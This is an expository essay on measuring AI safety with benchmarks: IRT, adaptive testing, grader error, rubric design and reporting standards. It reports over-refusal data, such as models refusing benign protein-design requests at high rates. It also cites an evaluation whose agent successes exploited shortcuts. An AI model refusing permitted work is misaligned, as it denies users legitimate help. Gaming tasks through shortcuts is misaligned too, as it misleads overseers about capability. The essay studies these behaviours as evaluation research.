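*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two recent studies, fitted the two-parameter formula to results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The study used one response per model and item, graded with each benchmark's own method. Dropping unanswered items and those on which every model got the same verdict left 5,067 items.

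They then tried adaptive testing, which repeatedly picks the item that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's level, grades the response and updates the estimate. They estimated the items' parameters from three-quarters of the models and tested the procedure on the rest. About ten items were enough to approximate the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that sound harmful). The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.92 to 0.94.

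The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that random selection also caught up on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts. They explain that only a few items discriminate sharply, so adaptive selection uses those up early, and a larger random sample contains some of them anyway. A simpler reason is that both studies try to estimate the result on the full benchmark. Adaptive selection picks unusual items by design, while the average of a random sample approaches the full average as the sample grows.

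Spagliardi and colleagues covered six benchmarks, using HELM's published results for four of them. The benefit of adaptive selection varied a lot. On AIR-Bench, six adaptive items reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random selection had caught up with adaptive selection by 17 items. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000.

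Even a short test that perfectly reproduced a saturated score would do little to help compare leading models. These experiments judge short tests by how closely they match the full score, so a test that succeeds also reproduces the full score's ceiling and grading errors. A rank correlation of 0.92 across models ranging from a billion to around a trillion parameters mostly reflects easy comparisons. The errors are also large compared with the differences that matter here. The best fixed set of 25 items for measuring how readily models refuse had a typical error of 0.047 on a score from 0 to 1, or nearly five percentage points. That is small enough to spot a training run that has gone badly wrong, but too large to confirm a one-point gap. Adaptive selection can only choose from existing items, so if even the hardest is well below a model's level, none of them will measure that model well.

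### Does IRT separate models that share a high score?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that modelling item difficulty helps separate models that score near the ceiling. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart.

Much of that spread comes from the shape of the scale. On 1,000 items, those two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a difference that a paired test would detect easily. The scale stretches small differences near the top and the noise in them. If all the items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.5, a second failure would lower a model's level by 0.46 units, even if that failure was a false alarm by the grader. The standard error for a model with one failure would be about 0.67 units. The estimated levels also put the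 models in almost the same order as the raw scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

A model that passes every item has no finite best estimate of its level, because a higher level always fits a perfect record slightly better. The software returns a finite number only because it has a built-in assumption that levels follow a bell curve around zero. Two models with perfect scores on the same items get the same estimate.

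### One score can mix several behaviours

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one level could describe safety in general, using the 134 models that had a valid verdict on every item. They estimated a level for each model on each of eight benchmarks and looked for common factors behind those levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The number of factors is uncertain because one of their criteria supported two instead of three, but every test rejected a single factor.

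Harmful-request benchmarks were at one end of the refusal strictness dimension, and OR-Bench-Hard was at the other. Levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. These opposing differences partly cancel out in an average of all eight scores.

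The three groups of benchmarks also differ in how they were graded. Language models judged the four benchmarks on the strictness factor, a search for fixed phrases graded the two on contextual harm, and a classifier and a text-similarity score graded the two on truthfulness. Differences in grading may therefore explain part of the separation between the factors. Regrading all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help to settle this.

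Stewart and colleagues found that a single level doesn't fit even HarmBench alone. Their audit used HELM's verdicts on 81 models and 398 items. They hid a fifth of the verdicts, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(the probability given to the verdict that occurred), so lower is better. The best formula with a single level had a log-loss of 0.322, while a formula with separate levels for three types of item had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual verdict rose from 72% to 77%.

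The three types are direct requests (199 items), requests with added context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). Separate levels for seven topics of harm did only slightly better than the three types, at 0.255.

The ordinary two-parameter formula with a single level had a log-loss of 0.470, far worse than the 0.330 for the simpler Rasch formula. The fitting procedure probably failed, because the two-parameter formula also fitted the training data worse, even though it includes the Rasch formula as a special case. The conclusion doesn't depend on this result, since going from one level to three still lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 when all items had equal discrimination.

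Copyright differs most clearly from the other categories. Levels on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright level. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Two levels still predicted better than one after they removed the copyright items (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright does not fully explain the advantage of a second level.

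A HarmBench gap in HELM's table may have little to do with dangerous requests. Copyright makes up a quarter of the items, so a model that scores four points higher on those items and the same on the rest leads by one point overall.

### Items that work differently for two developers

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from two groups have the same estimated level but different chances of passing it. An overall difference between the groups is not DIF. In the HarmBench audit, closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507, yet no item showed DIF between them under the audit's strict threshold.

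Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated level and compared the developers' pass rates on each item within each band. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences and took the value that the most extreme item exceeded in only 5% of them. Thirteen items exceeded this threshold, but only one did when they estimated a separate level for each of the three item types.

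Mixing item types can by itself create differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose model X passes 270 of 300 ordinary items and 60 of 100 copyright items, while model Y passes 240 and 90. Both pass 330 of 400, so an analysis that gives each model one overall level treats them as roughly equal. The copyright items then seem to favour Y's developer, and the ordinary items seem to favour X's. If the analysis instead compares models with the same copyright level, the discrepancy on the copyright items disappears.

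Y really is better than X on copyright, but scoring the types separately moves that difference from the individual items into the copyright level. Stewart and colleagues also note that each type's level comes from the items under test, so it can absorb real differences between developers. The fall from 13 items to one is evidence against reading the 13 as quirks of particular prompts, but not evidence that the two developers' models behave alike.

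Some unevenness also remained with separate levels. At a looser threshold that should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance, the single-level analysis flagged 94 and the analysis with separate levels flagged 50. Part of this excess may exist because one developer's models share training methods, while the simulations treated every model as independent.

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is a weak check on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one developer's responses slightly more often on every item, the estimated levels of that developer's models would fall and no item would stand out. The analysis could detect a bias concentrated in a few items, but it couldn't show whether the judge or the models caused it. It therefore can't show whether the difference between the two developers' average scores (0.889 for Anthropic, 0.866 for OpenAI) comes from the models or the judges.

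### When legitimate requests count

A model can get a high score on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. *RefusalBench* shows how much this can distort a ranking. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests, with the same kind of task but a different target in each request. The benign version targets a harmless human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, 19 models responded to each request five times, and AI judges classified the responses.

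The last column of the table is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones. This is Youden's J again, but here it measures how well the tested model, rather than a grader, tells the two kinds of request apart.

| Model | Refused overall | Refused benign | Refused dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
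| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but its refusals barely depended on the target. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but first by J.

Both Claude models refused every dual-use request, so a test made only of those requests would have found no difference between them. But the newer model refused benign requests more than twice as often as the older one. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy. The benchmark's developers think filters around the model may account for some of these refusals, so the figures describe the service users get rather than the model alone.

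J depends on which requests a model should refuse, and the dual-use requests still have a plausible research purpose. The benchmark also has 15 openly harmful requests, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the time. If these replace the dual-use requests in the calculation, Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, second only to Grok's. J also gives equal weight to helping with a dangerous request and refusing a legitimate one. Someone who thinks the first mistake is far worse could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to Grok 4.20. Preferring Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 is harder to justify on these results, since the newer model did no better on the dual-use requests.

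### How grading errors enter the formula

Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, worked out what an imperfect automatic grader does to IRT. Their application was the reading section of PISA, an international school test. If correct verdicts follow the two-parameter formula, and the grader has a fixed detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, then

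chance of a pass verdict = (1 − D) + (D − F) × P

For the usual judge, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms, the chance of a pass verdict is always between 10% and 98%.

The two-parameter formula lets the predicted pass rate approach 100%. For an item four units below the model's level, it gives a flag probability of 0.25%, but false alarms alone produce flags eight times as often. Only about 10% of the flags on such an item are real failures, yet under the formula, each one is strong evidence that the model's level is lower.

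Suppose the item parameters come from error-free verdicts, and this judge then grades a large set of equally difficult items, each with a discrimination of 1.5. A model whose true ability is four units above the items' difficulty is estimated to be about 2.5 units above it. A model that is truly three units above is estimated at about 2.3, so the one-unit gap between the models shrinks to about 0.2.

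Grading errors also reduce the information in the verdicts. This information is the square of the curve's slope divided by the product of the chances of a pass verdict and a flag. It falls from 0.56 to 0.44 for a matched item, and from 0.0055 to 0.0005 for the item that is four units too easy. About 900 such easy items now provide as much information as one matched item, compared with about 100 under a perfect grader.

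The same problem occurs when a strong student slips on an easy question. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, give an example with ten questions. A student who gets only the five easiest right has an estimated level of 0.061. If the student also misses the easiest question, the estimate drops to −0.755, the same as for missing any other one of the five. The paper's method, which allows for a 2% chance of a slip and for guessing only on questions far above the student's level, gives this student 0.056.

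### Whether an upper limit helps

The four-parameter model is a formula with both a lower and an upper limit. In 1981, Frederic Lord and Mark Barton recalculated thousands of students' scores on four exams with the upper limit lowered to 0.99 and 0.98, and found changes too small to matter. According to Jian and colleagues, research on the idea then stalled for 25 years. In 2009, Kelly Rulison and Eric Loken found that an upper limit helped strong students recover in adaptive tests after missing the first two questions. Another researcher replied in 2011 that very able students rarely make such mistakes.

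An ordinary exam has plenty of questions near a strong student's level, so one slip matters little. One error matters more for a leading model on a saturated benchmark, because nearly all the evidence about the model comes from a handful of flags. Errors also matter in a ten-item adaptive test, where one early false alarm can make the test select items that are too easy.

The evidence from safety benchmarks seems to go against the upper limit, but the comparison is weak. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the more elaborate formulas on each of their eight benchmarks. A lower limit improved the fit only on HarmBench, perhaps because the judge there was lenient on some items. An upper limit never improved the fit, and on several benchmarks it made the fit worse. That can't happen if the software finds the best solution, because the simpler formula is a special case. The software failed to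 find it because there were thousands of parameters and only about 170 models. The result shows that estimating a separate upper limit for every item is impractical with so few models, but it doesn't rule out false alarms by judges.

A more practical approach is to measure the judge's error rates on human-labelled responses and enter them in the formula as fixed values. Bengs and colleagues show that the error rates can be estimated separately this way. The rates need to be roughly accurate. In the ten-question example, a four-parameter formula with an assumed 20% chance of guessing and 5% chance of slipping on every question gave an estimate of −1.817 for a student who missed the third-easiest question, much further off than the two-parameter estimate.

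A limit shared by all models, like a correction with shared error rates, can't account for a judge whose error rates differ between models. Suppose the formula is set for 2% false alarms, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of one model's safe responses. If that model is truly four units above the items' difficulty, the extra percentage point lowers its estimate to about 2.8. In a version by Bengs and colleagues, the error rates vary with the test-taker's level, but two equally safe models with different writing styles would still get the same rates.

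Upper limits have worked better for finding bad items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using 114 models. For each item, they compared whether an upper limit of 1 or 0 fitted the data better. If 0 fits better, stronger models are more likely to disagree with the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key according to reference labels that AI models had produced. A much simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%.

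A safety tester could use the simple version to look for items where the judge flags strong models more often than weak ones, which might include requests that call for a careful explanation. Neither version can detect false alarms scattered over many items, and both have little information to use when nearly every model passes. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items.

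### Too few models, too closely related

Exam boards estimate item parameters from thousands of people, but the largest safety study had 192 models. Small samples produce extreme estimates. For example, if all the models below some ability level fail an item and all those above it pass, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models in half. They used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, then estimated the same items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Without this step, a tester who picks the items that look most informative is mostly picking items whose estimates were high by chance.

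The models are also related. The largest group in that study was 36 models from Alibaba, many of them variants of one another. If five versions of a model share a weakness and fail the same item, the formula treats the failures as five independent pieces of evidence when there may be little more than one. The design effect for clustered items applies to models too. If the 21 OpenAI models in the HarmBench audit had a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for level, they would provide only as much information as three independent models. Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing models whose pass/fail patterns had pairwise correlations below 0.8, although this shrinks an already small pool.

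Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters also depend on the pool of models used to estimate them. The newest Claude models in the larger study were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Every current model may now pass an item that separated those models, and the old data can't show which items are hard for the new ones.

The study also used only one response per item, and verdicts can change between responses. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried some of the same services again, the verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and 25% of items on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They attribute the larger figure to a scoring method sensitive to small changes near its threshold.

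IRT is most useful to someone who runs a benchmark on many models over several years and needs to know which items still separate them. For one-off evaluations, Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark and avoiding IRT's extra assumptions. That advice applies to a single comparison between two leading models, since a paired test on the grader's verdicts needs no estimates of item difficulty.

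## Writing items and rubrics that still separate strong models

When every leading model passes almost all of a benchmark's items, designers need to write harder ones. A blunt request for a bomb recipe usually gets a refusal that any grader can recognise. A request with a plausible professional reason may get a warning, some general information and one detail that the model should have left out. Graders disagree most about partial answers like this, so a designer who keeps only the items they agree on may be left with the ones that every model passes.

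### How much grading accuracy a harder item can lose

The table compares the two models that would fail 0.5% and 1.0% of a set of easy items, or 41% and 59% of a harder set. It shows how many items a tester needs to detect the difference with 80% power, assuming one response per item, judges that do worse on the harder items, and independent judge errors on the two models. The last column shows how much more often the judge would have to flag the safer model's responses, safe and unsafe alike, to produce a tie.

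| Items | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Items needed | Extra strictness that hides the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 21,000 | 0.44 points |
| Hard | 90% | 2% | 160 | 15 points |
| Hard | 75% | 25% | 500 | 9 points |
| Hard | 60% | 40% | 3,200 | 3.5 points |

Random grading errors are therefore a weak reason to avoid hard items. With 500 hard items, a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time separates the models as well as a much better judge does with 21,000 easy ones.

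Bias is a more serious worry. The hard items in the third row tolerate about 20 times as much extra strictness as the easy ones, but hedged answers also give a judge more room to treat two models differently. A 9-point bias is plausible. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions changed the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 by more than 18 points, though part of that change came from DeepSeek V3 complying more often.

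An item can also be hard for models and easy to grade. Suppose a user mentions a kidney disease early in a conversation and later asks what dose of a painkiller to take. A model may fail to connect the two. Graders will disagree if the rubric has them check for "harmful medical advice", but they will mostly agree if it has them check for a warning that the disease lowers the safe dose.

Writing that second rubric takes several drafts. The UK AI Security Institute typically has people or AI systems answer its draft questions, then revises the questions and grading guidance together. It repeats this process two or three times.

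### Measuring both properties on a pilot set

In a pilot, a designer might give each draft item to six strong models, collect ten responses from each, and have people label them without knowing which model wrote them. Weak models would make the item look useful merely by failing it. For each item,

separation = variance of the models' failure rates − average of r × (1 − r) ÷ (responses per model − 1)

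where r is one model's observed failure rate. The subtracted term is the variance that chance would produce. If the six models fail 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 times out of ten, the variance is 0.056 and the chance term is 0.018, which leaves 0.038. The models' true failure rates on this item then have a standard deviation of about 19 points. An item that every model always passes scores zero.

The failure rates should come from human labels where possible, because a judge may misread one model's style.

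The percentage of verdicts on which two judges agree is a biased measure of how gradable items are. It rises as failures become rarer, so it favours saturated items. A designer who required 95% agreement could keep the easy items and discard the useful ones, even if the judges were equally accurate on both.

Designers should compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels and calculate its detection and false-alarm rates separately. Sixty responses to one item are too few to estimate these rates, so they should pool similar items. Accurate grading doesn't guarantee that items separate leading models, so a set selected for it, such as ReliableBench, also needs a check that those models still differ on it.

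Running the judge several times shows which items have unstable verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, so about 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark would change in a repeat run. If flips were equally likely in each direction, the score would typically change by about 4 points. The worst 28% of questions needed at least 15 runs to reach 90% fidelity. These were judgements of general quality, but designers of safety benchmarks can use the same check to find rubrics that need rewriting.

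When an item separates the models but the judge grades it badly, the designer should try a clearer rubric before dropping the item. If that fails, people can grade it instead. Items that every model passes are still worth keeping in small numbers, because a future model might fail them.

After picking items that separate the models widely in a pilot, the designer needs to confirm the choice with fresh responses, since part of that separation is luck. If somebody rewrites items during the pilot until model A fails them, A will look less safe than a model B that wasn't used to select them.

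### What a severity scale adds

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe that harm would be. Pass/fail verdicts don't record severity, so two models that each fail ten items in 1,000 can get the same score even if one wrote insults and the other wrote usable poison recipes.

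A scale also gives partial answers a separate level, but each extra level adds a boundary on which graders can disagree. Suppose five levels are equally common, and each of two graders has a 10% chance of placing a response one level too high and a 10% chance of placing it one too low, where such a level exists. The graders choose the same level 72% of the time. If a tester merges the five levels into pass and fail, the graders agree 93% of the time.

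Averaging severity scores with three or more levels can reverse the order of two models, even if the judge has the same error rates on both. With pass/fail verdicts, such errors shrink the gap but, on average, don't reverse it, provided the judge flags failures more often than safe responses. Suppose safe responses score 0, mild failures 1 and severe failures 2. Model X has mild failures in 4% of responses, for a true average of 0.040, and model Y has severe failures in 2.5%, for 0.050. If the judge rates 30% of mild failures as severe and 40% of severe failures as mild, X averages 0.052 and Y 0.040, which makes X look less safe than Y.

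The score assigned to each level is also a choice. If severe failures counted as 1.5 instead of 2, Y's true average would fall to 0.0375, below X's. A tester should therefore publish the number of responses at each level for each model, and have people check every response that either a judge or a first human reader rated severe.

Changing the scale can change the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judge designs using ten reasoning models. When the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the scale alone shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. So a pass/fail score derived from a five-level scale may differ from one the judge gives directly.

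The same researchers had judges mark 600 question-answer pairs as right or wrong. More detailed instructions made the judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient, while design choices rarely affected accuracy. A judge that gets stricter without becoming more accurate misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Near the ceiling, that change makes a score worse, and it would not be visible in an accuracy figure.

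Fine scales can also suggest more precision than a benchmark has. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A gap below the noise floor is hard to tell from measurement error, and the median improvement that papers reported was 0.28 points. The paper concludes that changing the rubric and the scale costs less than adding items or judges, yet designers almost never experiment with either.

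### One overall verdict or separate criteria

When a rubric has several requirements, a judge can give one overall verdict or answer yes or no on each requirement. Separate answers show which requirement caused a flag and where two graders disagree. Zhu points out that publishing a judge's error rates also shows a team which lines to rewrite.

Separate criteria accumulate false alarms, though. If any single violation fails a response, and the judge wrongly flags a share F of safe responses on each of k criteria,

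overall false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F)^k

provided the errors are independent. Five criteria with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% each give an overall rate of 2%. With 57 criteria at 1% each, it is 44%.

Asking for an overall verdict avoids this arithmetic, but the verdict may not follow from the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely it does. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares two responses. The judge scored the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the formula

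overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + unexplained part

and calculated

share explained (R²) = 1 − squared prediction errors ÷ squared deviations from the average verdict

with both quantities summed over all the verdicts. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the criteria and took whichever explained more. A judge that always combined its criterion scores in the same way would come close to 100%.

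The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B, it was 52% when the judge reasoned before answering and about 60% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87% to 91% without.

These percentages are not error rates, because the judge had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in code and more to style in a poem would be following those instructions, but a formula with fixed weights would count the difference as unexplained. The benchmark also recorded a tie whenever the software couldn't extract an answer. Still, a reader who knew the criteria and saw the scores could not have predicted many of these verdicts.

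The criteria were barely distinct either, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. The judge may form a general impression and repeat it for all five criteria, in which case a polished response also scores as safe. Or good models may tend to be good at everything. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Converting the verdicts into Elo ratings hid these problems. The Elo formula explained nearly 100% of the variance, so the ranking looked much more orderly than the judgements behind it.

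These were older judges on a general chat benchmark. Newer ones seem better at combining their own answers, but *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem. The team simplified OpenAI's published rules for its models into 57 short ones. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, then checked 500 exchanges against the rules, five times each. In one condition, the judge saw a single rule per call. In the other, it saw all 57, judged the response against each one and then said whether it broke any.

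In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two conditions, and almost all of these shifts were towards leniency. The largest shifts were often on style, such as being concise, but all six judges were also more lenient on a rule against pursuing objectives that nobody had given the model. The overall verdicts almost always matched the judge's answers from the same call, so the judges combined their answers correctly and the difference came from how they read each rule.

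A judge counted as inconsistent on an exchange if its overall verdict differed from the one implied by its separate answers. The inconsistency rate rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this rise could come from false alarms accumulating over the separate checks. The shifts on individual rules are stronger evidence of leniency because they compare the same rule on the same exchanges.

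Neither result shows which reading is correct, because the experiment measured consistency and had no correct answers to compare against. In another exchange that Liao and colleagues published, a slightly drunk passenger asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the AI model says yes. Reasonable people could disagree about how to label that advice, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled it as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but as encouraging safe behaviour when it saw the full set of rules.

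Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Requiring an answer for every rule, instead of simply asking for an overall verdict, made three judges more consistent but made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less so.
- Training Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdicts match its separate answers cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38% on new exchanges. They note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.
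- Rewriting the rules with an automated system removed the inconsistency on 18% to 21% of new exchanges and introduced it on 4%. The revised sets said which rules took priority and when exceptions applied.

Adding a criterion to a benchmark's rubric can change the verdicts on the existing criteria. Scores from before and after the change are then comparable only if the tester regrades the old responses. For a close comparison, the safest design is probably to grade a handful of criteria in separate calls and have a program combine the answers by a published rule. The tester needs human labels to estimate each criterion's false-alarm rate.

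### What evaluators should report

Anthropic notes in its recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations that "safer than its predecessor" means a model scored better on tests somebody built. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks applicants for research grants to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, cite the evidence for that choice and admit gaps in it. It also asks them to count refusing too much as a failure, as well as causing harm.

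Three other documents give more detail on what a report should contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is for outside testers of frontier models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is by the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes.

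| Matter to report | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the claim concerns capability, safeguards or a comparison | The threat, and which results would rule a capability in or out | The question and the intended context of use |
| Grading | The scoring method, identical for all models in a comparison | The grading model, any changes to it, and how the criteria arose | The judge's version and instructions |
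| Human checks | Review of samples for exploits and broken tasks | Agreement between human graders; whether anyone compared the judge with people or other judges | How far people audited the verdicts |
| Uncertainty | Not listed | Uncertainty measures and number of runs | Confidence intervals for almost every result |
| Saturation | Not listed | Not listed | How scores cluster or differ between models |
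| Conflicts of interest | Not listed | Not listed | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |

OpenAI's playbook is strongest on keeping the set-up equal and checking whether successes are genuine. It cites an evaluation in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes exploited shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The playbook is not meant to settle how to test claims about a model's propensities, which is what a safety evaluation does under Anthropic's definition.

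McCaslin and colleagues ask for most of what a reader needs to assess one model's score. But for the judge, their checklist requires a report to state only whether anyone compared it with human graders, so a report could comply without publishing the judge's error rates.

Of the three, the AAIMES Network is the most explicit about judges and the only one to mention saturation. Its advice on comparing two models is weaker because it relies on whether their confidence intervals overlap. If one model passes 90 of 100 items and another passes the same 90 plus six more, the intervals overlap, yet McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.03.

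None of the three lists asks for the number of discordant items or for the judge's error rates on each model separately. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a small gap is larger than chance or grading error would produce. For a claim that one model is safer than another by a point or less, a report should disclose at least:

- the exact version and settings of both models, including any filters around them, and whether the set-up was identical
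- the number of items, how many are variants of the same request, and how many responses each model gave
- the full rubric, the judge's version and instructions, the rule for combining criteria, and how the tester counted missing or unreadable verdicts
- the number of items that both models passed, both failed, only the first failed and only the second failed
- for each model, how many safe responses and how many failures people labelled, how many of each the judge flagged, how the tester chose them, and whether the labellers could see the verdict or the model's name
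- a confidence interval for the gap that allows for related items and for uncertainty about the judge
- how many models, benchmarks and judges the tester tried, which comparison they chose in advance, and who paid for the work

The list includes the judge's version because a new judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out. If people have reviewed every discordant item and a random sample of the rest, as in the earlier plans, their verdicts can replace the judge's error rates.

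Some prompts are too dangerous to publish, and others would stop being useful as tests if they leaked into training data. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators to withhold such material, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing it to an independent body that can vouch for it in the report. A developer can still publish a file that lists, for each item, an arbitrary number, a label for its group of variants, and the verdicts for both models. The file contains no dangerous text, and anyone can use it to recalculate the gap and its interval.

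## Do reported gaps between leading models hold up?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It also scored slightly lower on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error.

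The summary doesn't quantify these differences, but an older card from the same company gives rates and margins that show how large a "slight" difference has to be before it means much.

### What a published margin covers

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that broke its usage policy. The rate was 98.45% (±0.46) in standard mode and 99.06% (±0.36) with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before answering.

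The margins show roughly how many responses lie behind them. If they are 95% margins, the usual formula gives

responses = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ margin²

where r is the failure rate. This comes to about 2,800 responses in each mode and 5,600 for both together. (If the margins are single standard errors, the counts are about a quarter as large.) The three results fit together so well that the margins very probably come from this formula, which treats every response as independent and every verdict as correct. They cover chance, then, but not related prompts or grading errors. If both modes answered the same prompts and their failures had a correlation of 0.5, the overall margin should have been ±0.36 instead of ±0.29.

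Claude Opus 4 scored between 97% and 98% on the same test, so the newer model led by between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because its margin of error is only about half a point. But the same gap would appear if the two models were equally safe and the judge wrongly flagged 0.8 to 1.8 points more of Opus 4's safe responses. Differences in style alone can plausibly cause that many extra false flags.

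If Anthropic's current test is about as large, and the verdicts on two models differ for 1% of responses, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 points. It would often miss a smaller drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

### A drop on one topic

Opus 5.5's drop is concentrated in one topic. If requests about illegal substances make up 5% of the test and account for an overall drop of 0.5 points, the harmless rate on that topic has fallen by 10 points. A judge with a general bias against the new model's style would probably raise false alarms on other topics too, so such a bias is a poor explanation for this pattern.

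The drop could still come from the rubric. For example, if Opus 5.5 gives more advice on how drug users can avoid an overdose, graders might count that as help with drug use under one rubric and as sensible safety information under another. In a test of 5,600 responses, the hypothetical 10-point drop would be 28 responses, which people could read in a morning.

When a card reports results for many topics, some will also change by chance. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A tester who compares two equally safe models on 15 independent topics at the 5% significance level has a 54% chance of finding at least one false difference.

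Anthropic also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and left out the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, but helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate. Both results could come from Opus 5.5 being more willing to help with any request. Without the two rates for each model, a reader can't tell whether Opus 5.5 got worse at telling malicious requests from the others.

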